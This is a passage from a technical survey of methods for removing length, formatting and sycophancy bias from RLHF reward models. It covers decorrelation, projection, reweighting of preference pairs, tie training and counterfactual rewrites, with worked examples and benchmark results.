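For this to work, a few factors must account for most of the correlation, each factor must affect many features, and the parts of the features that the factors don't explain must satisfy their own irrepresentable condition. The theory covers logistic regression, so this method is easier to apply to preference data than preconditioning is. Estimating the factors adds an error of order $1/\sqrt p$, which is small only when the number of features, $p$, is large. In a logistic simulation with 200 observations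 and three relevant features out of 500, the method found exactly the right set in 83% of runs. The Lasso did so in 3% and kept 15 features on average. When the features were uncorrelated, the success rates were similar, at 91% for the method and 89% for the Lasso.

A developer shouldn't use the fitted model directly as a reward, because its weights on the factors are unpenalised. A factor estimated from features that include word count rises with word count, so padding could raise the score even if word count's own weight were zero. It is safer to use the procedure only to select features, then refit the model on those features without the factors.

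The method also doesn't suit a short list. In the three-attribute example, the first principal component mixes length with all three attributes. Once the model includes that component, the way to reproduce the true score with the smallest penalty is to put a weight of about −1.73 on the leftover part of length and none on the attributes, since three weights of 1 would incur a larger penalty. Refitting the selected feature would then produce a reward for length alone.

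### Gram–Schmidt and the order of the columns

Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, keep each transformed feature tied to one original feature. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation leaves the first feature as it is. It replaces the second with the part that the first doesn't predict, the third with the part that the first two don't predict, and so on, rescaling each to the same size. The full method has three steps:

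1. Rank the features by how well they predict the outcome, using a screening method based on ridge regression.
2. Orthogonalise them in that order.
3. Run stability selection with the Lasso on the transformed features.

They prove that the irrepresentable condition then holds if no feature is an exact combination of the others and every relevant feature comes before the irrelevant ones that correlate with it.

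A simulation shows how much depends on the order of the features. It used 100 observations of five features, with the second equal to 0.8 times the first and only the first affecting the outcome. The Lasso selected the first column. After the two features swapped places, it again selected the first column, which now held the irrelevant feature.

Since one feature is an exact multiple of the other, no method could have distinguished them from these data. But the order of the features also matters when the correlation is imperfect. Suppose completeness alone drives preferences, with a weight of 1, and has a correlation of 0.95 with length. If completeness comes first, the transformed weights are 1 for completeness and 0 for length. If length comes first, length gets a weight of 0.95, and the part of completeness that is uncorrelated with length gets only 0.31. Any penalty between those two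 values keeps length and drops completeness. Detecting a weight of 0.31 also takes about ten times as many comparisons as detecting a weight of 1, so features late in the order have the same noise problem as with preconditioning.

In the three-attribute example, ranking by raw covariance with the score puts length first, at 1.2 against 1 for each attribute. The transformed weights are then 1.2 for length and 0.57, 0.69 and 0.87 for the attributes, which makes length the last feature the penalty would remove. If the attributes come first, they each keep a weight of 1. The leftover part of length is $\ell-0.4\,(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, and its covariance with the true score is

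$$1.2-0.4\times3=0 .$$

Length has nothing left to explain, and the Lasso leaves it out.

Ranking features by ridge regression can avoid the mistake of ranking them by raw covariance. With a light penalty, the ranking roughly follows the features' unpenalised weights, which puts length last. In this example, length moves to first place only when the penalty exceeds 2.6 times a feature's variance. A developer with named attributes doesn't need a data-driven ranking and can put the quality attributes first. That order credits quality with everything it shares with length, which is what the developer wants if annotators care only about quality.

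Nouraie and colleagues tested the ranking step on 50 observations of 500 features in five correlated groups, with one relevant feature per group. With ranking, the selections became more stable and more accurate. When they skipped ranking and put each relevant feature last in its group, the selections became more stable but never included a relevant feature. That result was almost guaranteed, because at most 50 columns can be mutually orthogonal with 50 observations, and the relevant features were in columns 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, where only rounding error remained. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, since 500 columns with 50 observations are always linearly dependent. In another simulation with only 20 features, the full method still helped.

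Putting the rating first also helps a little when ratings are noisy. At reliability 0.25, it gives the rating a weight of 0.50 and length a weight of 0.47. A penalty between those weights keeps only the rating, which the ordinary Lasso couldn't do at any penalty. But a developer would need very many comparisons to hit such a narrow range.

### Penalising correlation during training

A dense reward model has no list of named features to orthogonalise, so its developers remove the correlation from the score instead. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains two linear heads on the same hidden state. Training pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to, while the sum of the two scores predicts the preferences. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other as the reward. ODIN measures dependence on length by linear correlation and handles only length bias.

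Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, extend the idea to several surface features at once. They call their method PRISM, though it has nothing to do with the preference dataset of that name. It needs a function that measures each surface feature. Simple code measures length and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates attributes such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) from 0 to 10. For a pair whose scores differ by $\Delta r$, the loss is

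$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r-\lambda_1K)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2 .$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the reward and surface feature $j$ across a training batch. $K$ is a weighted average of kernels, one per feature. Each kernel equals 1 when the two answers match on its feature and falls toward 0 as they differ. Subtracting $K$ requires a larger score gap for pairs with similar surface features, so these pairs have more influence on the fit.

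The kernel term is probably the weaker of the two. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the term can increase a pair's influence by at most 11%. The correlation term pools answers to different prompts, so it also penalises the model for giving high scores on prompts that call for long answers. The list of attributes also includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, and a penalty for correlating with helpfulness works against the purpose of a reward model.

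On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other models and 83.6 for a plain Bradley–Terry model of similar size. Its correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. RM-Bench is a more direct test because it varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. PRISM had the best average on it, 71.0 against 70.1 for the next model. But on the Hard split, where the incorrect answer has the more attractive style, PRISM scored only 46.9, and five of the twelve other models did better. So near-zero correlations didn't stop it from preferring well-presented wrong answers. The other models were also trained on different data, so the comparison of methods is less certain.

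A linear correlation can miss part of the bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward rose almost linearly with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. Subtracting a straight line from such a curve would penalise long answers too much. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

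1. Train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. Train a small network that sees only the length of an answer to predict the reward, by maximising the correlation between its prediction and the actual reward.
3. Continue training the reward model with an added penalty on that correlation, switching between the two networks every eight steps so that the fitted curve keeps up.

Zhao and colleagues trained the reward models on 30,000 pairs from rm-static, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and tested them on 5,000 more. People had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The correction lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the pairs where people hadn't chosen the longer answer, and slightly lowered it overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop doesn't show worse judgement, since a model that ranked by length alone would get every pair in the first group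 right. They treat a smaller accuracy gap between the two groups as a sign of success.

But equal accuracy is the wrong target if quality correlates with length. Suppose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and depend only on quality, with a weight of 1, and quality has a correlation of 0.6 with length. People then choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, close to the share in these data. A perfect reward model, which scores quality exactly and ignores length, would agree with people's choices in about 82% of those pairs and only 46% of the others. People who choose the shorter answer have often made a mistake, which the perfect model doesn't reproduce, so equalizing the two accuracies would make the model worse.

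### Editing a trained reward model

Other methods leave the training alone and change what the reward model computes afterwards. The projection method of Fein and colleagues starts from the pairs of concise and verbose solutions described earlier, in which both solutions are correct. They average the final hidden states of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. For every new answer they remove that direction from the hidden state $h$ before computing the score:

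$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p .$$

With a linear reward $w^\top h$, projecting $p$ out of $h$ is the same as replacing the weights $w$ with $w-(w^\top p)\,p$. The new weights are orthogonal to $p$, so the average effect of making a solution verbose is exactly zero over the pairs used to find $p$. Whether it is also zero for other pairs has to be tested.

The correction greatly reduced the effect of verbosity on accuracy for maths problems, both in the older DeBERTa model, which rewarded length, and in the newer models, which penalised it. On RewardBench 2, where answers are more varied, DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalised length, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected when a length penalty is removed. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

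Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers. They fitted a new direction on 293 prompts. On 512 AlpacaEval prompts not used for the fitting, the average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On held-out maths problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method failed for sycophancy. The five reward models preferred a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Projection reduced this agreement but caused other errors, such as agreeing less often with users who were right. A single direction apparently can't separate deference to the user from agreement with a correct answer.

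In a sparse model, subtracting $(w^\top p)\,p$ from $w$ would give a non-zero weight to every feature that verbosity changes. A developer could instead require $w^\top p=0$ during the L1 fit. If the features are named, $p$ would have large entries for word count and perhaps the number of paragraphs, and the constraint would make the weights on these cancel out.

*SteerRM* edits autoencoder features inside the network. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces bold type and lists, and a plain version of each. The method scores each feature by how much more active it is on the Markdown version, divided by how much that difference varies between pairs. It sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero and rebuilds the hidden state from the rest. Most of the high-scoring features were in the second to fourth of the network's 32 layers, and one responded to the asterisks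 that mark bold type.

Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose by 7.3 points on average, to 53.5%. It fell by 5.1 points, to 83.0%, on the Easy split, where the correct answer has the better formatting, and by 1.0 point on the split where both answers have the same format. All three splits use the same content, so a model unaffected by style would score the same on each. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to about 30. Some of the remaining gap may be due to a preference for length, which the method didn't target.

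The same study tried subtracting the average activation difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states, and overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. It attributes the drop to format and content sharing the same directions. This result doesn't count against projection, which removes only as much of the direction as an answer contains, because subtraction removes the same vector from every answer, including those with no formatting. For one model, accuracy fell to 21% on Easy and rose to 82% on Hard, so the subtraction had reversed the bias.

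Even the selective version can overcorrect when a developer reuses it on another model without checking. Using features found on a Skywork model raised the accuracy of another model, Tulu, from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard split but cut it from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy split.

### What the developer must know in advance

All these methods start from a bias that the developer has already named, but they need different information about it.

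| Method | What the developer supplies | What the method reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads (ODIN) | The length of each answer | Linear correlation between reward and length |
| Kernel and correlation penalties (PRISM) | A measuring function for each surface feature | Linear correlation between reward and each feature |
| Length fitting (FiMi-RM) | The length of each answer | Correlation between reward and a fitted curve of length |
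| Projection | Correct answers in concise and verbose versions | Average effect of verbosity on the reward |
| Suppressing autoencoder features | Answers with and without formatting, and an autoencoder for the network | Activity of the features that respond to formatting |

Word counts are easy to compute, but their correlation with reward doesn't show whether a model favours long or short answers. Skywork-Llama-8B's reward, for example, correlates positively with length even though the model is biased against long answers, so penalising the correlation would strengthen that bias. Comparing each answer with a rewrite of a different length shows the direction of the bias, provided the rewrite changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve.

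### When length carries quality

The main objection to removing the correlation is that some of it is legitimate. Suppose true quality $q$ and length $\ell$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of $r$, and a reward model already scores quality perfectly. Making its scores uncorrelated with length turns them into

$$q-r\,\ell .$$

The correlation with true quality falls from 1 to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.8 when $r=0.6$. An extra standard deviation of length now lowers the score by 0.6. If better answers tend to be longer, a reward uncorrelated with length has to penalise length. The kettle answer with the extra rinse would lose part of its credit for the rinse because describing it takes more words.

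If the correction fits a flexible enough curve, the corrected reward has the same average at every length. This removes any non-linear relation between length and quality from the reward, as well as the linear one, so in this respect a curve is worse than a straight line.

The loss is larger when the quality measurements are poor. In the example with reliability 0.25, the rating alone explains 25% of the variance in true quality. After a developer removes the rating's correlation with length, it explains only 11%.

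Shinoda and colleagues applied two existing length corrections to the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the other subtracts the estimated average reward at nearby lengths. On RM-Bench, the second raised Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy was 71.3%. The correction had replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias toward plain ones.

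They then used the reward models to label training data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With either correction, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 49.7% to about 47%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to at least 43%. Which figure matters depends on whether the judge has good reasons for preferring longer answers.

Their own method reduces accuracy less but also corrects less of the bias. It finds neurons whose activity correlates with length, bold type or three other surface features, and holds that activity at its median value. This changed FsfairX's Easy and Hard scores by less than a point each.

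One reply to the objection is to make the correction depend on the prompt. A request for a step-by-step guide calls for a longer answer than a yes-or-no question, and in the PRISM dataset length mattered more for longer prompts. According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing length corrections often overcorrect and hurt later performance. Zhao and colleagues write that Bu and colleagues' alternative adds a prompt analyser that adjusts the reward for each prompt. This protects long answers where users want them, but it doesn't determine whether the longer of two answers to the same prompt contains an extra step or just extra words.

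Holding quality fixed addresses that problem directly. Fein and colleagues aim for a reward that doesn't depend on length when two answers are equally correct, though it may still correlate with length overall. They can do this with maths problems because a program can check the final answer in both the shorter and longer versions. They acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where no comparable check can confirm that the longer version is no more complete.

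In a sparse model with named attributes, a developer can apply the same principle more widely by regressing length on the quality attributes and removing only the part of length they don't predict, as in the Gram–Schmidt ordering that puts quality first. If the attributes measure quality exactly, this removes no information about quality. With a rating of reliability 0.25, the removed part still has a correlation of 0.47 with true quality, so removing it loses information about quality as well as removing the incentive to pad.

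## Reweighting and adding preference pairs

A developer can also leave the features and scores alone and change the preference data, either by letting some pairs count more than others or by adding new ones. If pair $i$ counts with weight $v_i$, the fit minimises

$$L_v(w)=\frac{1}{\sum_i v_i}\sum_i v_i\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top d_i}\big).$$

The pair weights $v_i$ are separate from the feature weights $w$. Unequal pair weights make the estimates noisier, because the fit then depends mostly on the heavily weighted pairs. The effective sample size,

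$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same precision.

### Two ways to weight the same pairs

Suppose every pair contains one better and one worse answer, and the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. People choose the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. With each feature difference coded as +1 or −1, quality and length have a correlation of 0.6. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices exactly, with a weight of $\ln 9\approx2.20$ on quality and 0 on length. Adding an L1 penalty of any strength keeps the weight on length at 0.

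To make length independent of quality, the developer can give a weight of 0.625 to pairs in which the better answer is longer and 2.5 to the rest. Each group then makes up half of the total weight. Within each group, people still choose the better answer 90% of the time, so the reward model's weight on length stays at zero. The effective sample size falls to 64% of the number of pairs. With features coded this way, that share is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and quality before reweighting. If the better answer were longer in 95% of pairs, the correlation would be 0.9 and the share would be only 19%.

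Another developer might notice that the chosen answer is longer in 74% of pairs and use weights to bring this down to 50%. Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer then get a weight of 0.68, and the others get 1.92. This reduces the effective sample size less, to 77% of the original. But the fitted coefficients are now −1.05 for length and 2.20 for quality, so balancing has introduced a bias against longer answers that the original data did not have.

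| | Share of pairs | Better answer wins, original data | Better answer wins, independence weights | Better answer wins, balancing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 80% | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| Better answer is shorter | 20% | 90% | 90% | 96% |

Because the balancing weights depend on which answer people chose, they lower the log-odds of choosing the longer answer by $\ln(1.92/0.68)\approx1.05$ in every pair. This is the leakage term described earlier, and a gap in average length no longer cancels it.

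A strong L1 penalty can hide the negative weight on length. Balancing makes the average length gap zero, so as the penalty decreases, the model gives weight to quality first and none to length until the penalty falls to about 0.07. The penalty that Yao and colleagues used, about 0.009 at 3,200 comparisons, would be low enough for length to get a negative weight.

### Weights that make features uncorrelated

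With more than two features, the developer needs an algorithm to find the pair weights. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, choose weights that minimise the squared correlations between features. For pair differences in random order, their objective amounts to

$$\min_{v}\;\sum_{j\neq k}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i v_i\,d_{ij}\,d_{ik}\Big)^2 ,$$

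with non-negative weights that average about 1. Their algorithm alternates between updating these weights and fitting a weighted regression, with a limit on the sum of the absolute feature weights, as in the Lasso. They also cap the average squared pair weight. A cap of 2 keeps the effective sample size at or above about half the number of pairs.

They prove that if the number of features is fixed, suitable weights exist as the sample grows. One solution is the product of the features' separate densities divided by their joint density. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, estimate this ratio with a classifier:

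1. Build artificial rows by drawing each feature's value from a different, randomly chosen row, which breaks the correlations.
2. Train a classifier to tell the artificial rows from the real ones.
3. Weight each real row by the classifier's odds that it is artificial, then rescale the weights to average 1.

In the worked example, quality and length agree in 80% of real rows and 50% of artificial ones, so rows where they agree get a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and rows where they disagree get $0.5/0.2=2.5$. For logistic regression, Shen and colleagues adjust the method to decorrelate the features after weighting by the curvature of the loss, which also appears in the irrepresentable condition for logistic loss.

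These weights left the worked example's fit unchanged because the model was already correct. Both papers address models that leave something out. For instance, completeness may be worth more in a correct answer than in a wrong one, but a linear score has no term for the product of completeness and correctness. If length correlates with the missing term, the fit gives length a weight even when every attribute is measured perfectly. Making length independent of all the quality attributes also makes it independent of any function of them, including the missing term.

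Shen and colleagues show what this gains and costs. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible size of the missing term, $\sigma$ the noise in the outcome, and $\gamma^2$ the smallest eigenvalue of the features' weighted covariance matrix, which is near zero when features nearly duplicate each other. The error in the feature weights is then of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\gamma}+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}} .$$

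Decorrelating the features raises $\gamma$ and so reduces both terms, but it also lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$. With few pairs, the loss of precision can outweigh the gain.

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that, with unlimited data, weighted least squares gives every unstable feature a coefficient of exactly zero if the weights make all features fully independent. This holds even when the outcome depends non-linearly on the stable features. A feature is unstable here if it adds nothing to the prediction once the stable features are known. Length meets that definition if the feature list measures all of quality exactly.

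### How much correlation to remove

Reweighting pairs to make features fully independent can be impractical. Suppose two features are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 or more. If the weights make them independent without changing either one's distribution, the average squared weight is infinite, so a few pairs dominate the fit however many the developer collects. The same happens in the three-attribute example, because length has a correlation of 0.69 with the sum of the attributes.

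Yu and colleagues show that a sparse model needs much less. They extend Zhao and Yu's result to outcomes with a bounded non-linear part and prove that, if the irrepresentable sum stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the Lasso still finds the right features with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. The weights therefore only have to bring the sum below 1. The table shows roughly how much is lost by reweighting in the three-attribute example. It assumes normally distributed pair differences and the least variable weights that leave all other variances and correlations unchanged.

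| Length's correlation with each attribute after weighting | Irrepresentable sum | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no weighting) | 1.2 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | At most 28% |

A correlation of 0.2 is probably a better target than 0.3, because reliably excluding length takes many more pairs when the sum is close to 1.

Removing correlations among the quality attributes themselves is also wasteful. Yu and colleagues avoid this by alternating between weighting and selection. Each round of sparse selection gives feature $j$ a probability $\mu_j$ of being stable, and the next round multiplies the covariance between features $j$ and $k$ by $1-\mu_j\mu_k$ before squaring it. Two features that both look stable can then stay correlated. This could go wrong if the first round selects length. If length and completeness both have a probability of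 0.9, the factor is 0.19, so the weighting does little to decorrelate them. With named attributes, the developer can avoid the problem by decorrelating only the pairs that combine a surface feature with a quality attribute.

Another option is to decorrelate one feature at a time. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) weight the data so that a single target feature becomes independent of the rest, and spread out the largest weights until the effective sample size reaches a chosen minimum. They motivate this with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to two relevant and three irrelevant features, where each irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. The forest ranked the two relevant features highest when their correlation with each other was also 0.8, but ranked the irrelevant ones higher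 when it was 0.5. The Lasso would also go wrong in the second case, because the irrepresentable sum for an irrelevant feature rises from 0.89 in the first case to 1.07 in the second.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, address the loss of precision by running the same weighting algorithm from several random starting points and averaging the weights. They prove that if any weights set all covariances and means to zero, infinitely many do once $n$ exceeds $p(p+1)/2+1$, where $p$ is the number of features. Any average of these solutions is also a solution. Averaging $K$ sets of weights divides the variance part of their error by $K$, but leaves the algorithm's bias unchanged and doesn't remove errors that the sets share.

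That threshold is 211 pairs for 20 named attributes but about 2.1 million for 2,048 hidden coordinates, so weighting to remove every correlation is realistic only for a short list. The conditions on pair differences are linear in the weights, so for such a list the developer can also solve more directly for the non-negative weights that meet them with the smallest sum of squares. These weights give the largest possible effective sample size.

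### Why weighting doesn't repair a bad measurement

All of these methods assume that the features include every relevant attribute. Suppose the developer in the worked example doesn't observe which answer is better and has only a rating that picks the better one 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. An unweighted fit then gives length a weight of 0.94 and the rating 0.71.

Weights that make length independent of the rating change neither number. They depend only on the differences in rating and length, so among pairs with the same differences, people still choose each response as often as before. Length still helps predict the quality that the rating missed, and under an L1 penalty, length is still the first feature to enter the model. The effective sample size is 91%, higher than it would be if the rating measured quality perfectly, because the rating's errors weaken its correlation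 with length. A developer who checks only the weighted correlations and the effective sample size won't notice the problem.

Balancing the length of chosen answers subtracts 1.05 from length's weight again, leaving −0.11. This is close to zero only because the positive weight from the bad rating happens to be similar in size to the negative weight from balancing. With a rating that is right 90% of the time, balancing would leave −0.38. The developer can't tell how large the remaining bias is without knowing the rating's accuracy. The balanced model also ranks answers almost entirely by the rating, which finds the better answer in 75% of pairs, while choosing the longer answer would find it in 80%.

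### Reward models trained on weighted pairs

The most detailed experiment on weighting for reward models is in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026). They started from a benchmark that exposes the bias rather than from a list of features. They trained a dense reward model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on 74,508 Skywork pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of it and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. If versions that fit a given pair better also do better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They call this estimated effect a susceptibility and compute it from the covariance between the loss on the pair and the loss on the split.

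They used the susceptibilities to calculate pair weights intended to raise the loss on the Easy split and lower it on the Hard split, where style favours the wrong answer. They then retrained the model, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs with negative weights, which were about 5% of the total. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

| Pair weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
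|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Susceptibility, one target per split | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Susceptibility, separate targets by kind of prompt | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |
| Length only (single run) | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The first three rows are averages over five runs. With one target per split, the gap between the Easy and Hard scores fell from 45 points to 17, but the Easy score fell by as much as the Hard score rose. The model relied less on style but did not get better at recognising correct answers. Both the target and the test came from RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check.

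On prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, the weights caused the same kind of overcorrection as in the balancing example. The correct response to these prompts is a helpful answer, and the wrong one is a refusal. Easy accuracy on them fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a full answer to a refusal no more than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped. Resetting their weights to 1 raised Easy accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the overall gain on Hard.

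The length-only weights went much further, reversing the bias so that accuracy was higher on Hard than on Easy. They decreased as the chosen answer's length advantage grew, so they depended on people's choices, as balancing weights do. They were also extreme, since under the published formula the weight turns negative once that advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, although pairs more than one standard deviation from the average kept a weight of 1. If Wang and colleagues treated these negative weights like the others, many pairs had their labels reversed. The result is evidence against crude length weighting, but they acknowledge that a milder version might do less harm.

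Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Reusing the weights for other models without recalculating them raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also learns weights for preference data, to handle noisy labels and pairs of unequal value. It bases the initial weights on the model's uncertainty and the disagreement between predictions, then refines them step by step. Wang and colleagues point out that DORM weights whole datasets instead of single pairs and does not target a particular bias. Weighting against noise could even strengthen a length bias if it reduced the influence of pairs whose outcome the model considered improbable, because a model that favours length will give a low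 probability to a short answer winning.

It is less clear whether pair weights still matter when a large network trains until it fits every pair. The loss on each pair then approaches zero for any positive weight, so the weights may mostly affect the order in which the network learns the pairs. Swapped labels would still have an effect, because the network would fit those too. Wang and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, so their results don't show whether the effect would persist with longer training. A sparse linear model with a few dozen features usually can't fit every pair, and even when it can, the L1 penalty keeps its feature weights finite. Pair weights therefore continue to influence the model.

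### Adding ties

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features. A developer could take the complete kettle answer, write a padded version with the same steps, and label one of the two as preferred at random. Since the longer version is preferred only half the time, any weight on length makes the predictions for these pairs worse. The labels have to be random, because always preferring the shorter version would teach the model to penalise length.

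Ties help in the noisy-rating example, where weighting could not. With squared loss, an unpenalised fit gave length a weight of 0.495 and the rating 0.352. If the developer adds as many ties as there are ordinary pairs, with the same spread of length differences and the same rating for both versions, length's weight falls to 0.24 and the rating's rises to 0.43. More ties would bring length's weight closer to zero. Ties work because they add information that the original data lacked, which is that these particular differences in length have nothing to do with quality.

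In a sparse model, the benefit of adding ties depends on how the developer scales the features. Random labels add nothing to the average length gap, and ties leave the regression of length on the quality attributes unchanged. If the developer keeps the old scaling in the three-attribute example, the irrepresentable sum therefore stays at 1.2 and length still gets a nonzero weight under the L1 penalty. But ties widen the spread of length differences relative to the attributes, so rescaling every feature on the combined data has the same effect here as raising the penalty on length. If half the pairs are ties, rescaling lowers the sum to about 0.85, and the model can leave length out.

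Moya and colleagues tested ties on their synthetic hotel choices. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value whose surface attributes, such as lobby size, differed as much as possible. The researchers report that ties made up 70% of the training pairs.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation suppressed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
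| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the original kind of data didn't fall, and most of the drop in accuracy under a reversed correlation disappeared. The model probably still uses the surface attributes somewhat, since its accuracy differs between the three tests. In the smaller neural-network experiment, ties raised accuracy under a reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%.

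The developer has to know that two answers are equally good, which is easy with synthetic hotels but hard with real answers. Moya and colleagues say that near-ties also work, and suggest three ways to make them. If the developer knows the surface feature, they can change it directly. If the developer only suspects certain features, such as verbosity and formatting, they can rewrite answers to vary each one without changing the content. If the developer has no features in mind, they can combine answers from different prompts, for example two answers that both fail to address the question. Moya and colleagues tested ties built on known surface features and describe automatic construction as an open problem.

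### Counterfactual answers

Language models can write pairs that separate content from length, so developers don't have to find them. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers in two ways. Content-fixed rewrites change an answer's length by adding or removing filler and repetition. Length-fixed rewrites keep the length but degrade the content, for example by removing details.

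They started from 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer. For each pair, a reference reward model compared the two answers again after a content-fixed rewrite had changed the length of one of them. If its preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, Kim and colleagues classed the pair as length-biased. This applied to 47% of pairs. From these they built about 412,000 training examples of two types:

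1. The longer answer, rewritten to the length of the shorter one, loses to the shorter one.
2. An original answer beats a degraded version of the same length.

The test for length bias used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. A 3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs before the new training and 49.3% after it. The preference for length had largely gone, but guessing would give 50%, so the model hadn't learned to recognise the better short answers. Its accuracy on the first RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before and 50.6% after.

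Language models trained against the two versions of the reward model differed more. Training against the corrected version cut the average answer length from 2,048 to 1,118 and raised the win rate against Llama 2 7B from 28.5% to 32.6%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The unadjusted win rate rose even though the answers were much shorter, so the corrected reward probably favoured better content to some extent.

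These pairs would help a sparse linear model less than ties would. Both types compare answers of about the same length, so they provide almost no direct information about length's weight. In the noisy-rating example, adding any number of them would lower that weight only from 0.495 to about 0.45. A neural network can use such pairs to learn a better internal measure of quality, but a model with fixed features can't. The developer would do better to pair an answer with a rewrite that keeps its content the same and treat the two as a tie.

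The labels are another weakness. When the reference model prefers the short answer to a shortened version of the long one, Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the short answer has better content. They used a classifier to check that each content-fixed rewrite kept its meaning, but it could miss the loss of one small step. If GPT-4o-mini shortened the complete kettle answer by dropping the final rinse, the new pair would no longer compare the original contents. If it kept the rinse and the reference model still preferred the incomplete answer, the pair would teach the reward model that the rinse has no value.

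Crome, a 2025 method by Srivastava and colleagues, also trains reward models on synthetic counterfactual answers. Wang and colleagues describe it as an attempt to avoid naming the surface feature in advance. The developer then doesn't need a list of biases, but still needs to know which changes to an answer affect its quality. Developers could test that knowledge by having people judge a sample of the rewritten pairs before training on them.

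## Testing the corrected model under optimisation

A corrected reward model can show no length bias on a fixed set of answers and still cause a system to choose worse ones. The answers in this set, called audit data, were not selected for their scores. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring answers, and a correction changes which answers those are. Lamparth and colleagues are most concerned about reward bias substitution, in which a developer removes the reward for one surface feature and optimisation then changes another feature that correlates with it. Their theory covers any reward model that returns a single number, but they tested only dense ones.

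### What the correction sets to zero

Let $\phi$ be a list of features and $r$ a reward model's score. The linear reliance of the score on the features is the set of coefficients from regressing the score on them over the audit data:

$$g=\big(\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[\phi\,r].$$

The simplest correction for feature $j$ subtracts its contribution, giving the new score $r-g_j\phi_j$. On the same audit data, reliance on feature $j$ is then exactly zero, and reliance on every other feature is unchanged. A developer who corrects for length and then measures reliance on it again with that data will therefore always find none. In a sparse linear model with all its features on the list, $g$ contains the model's weights, and the correction deletes length's weight without refitting the others.

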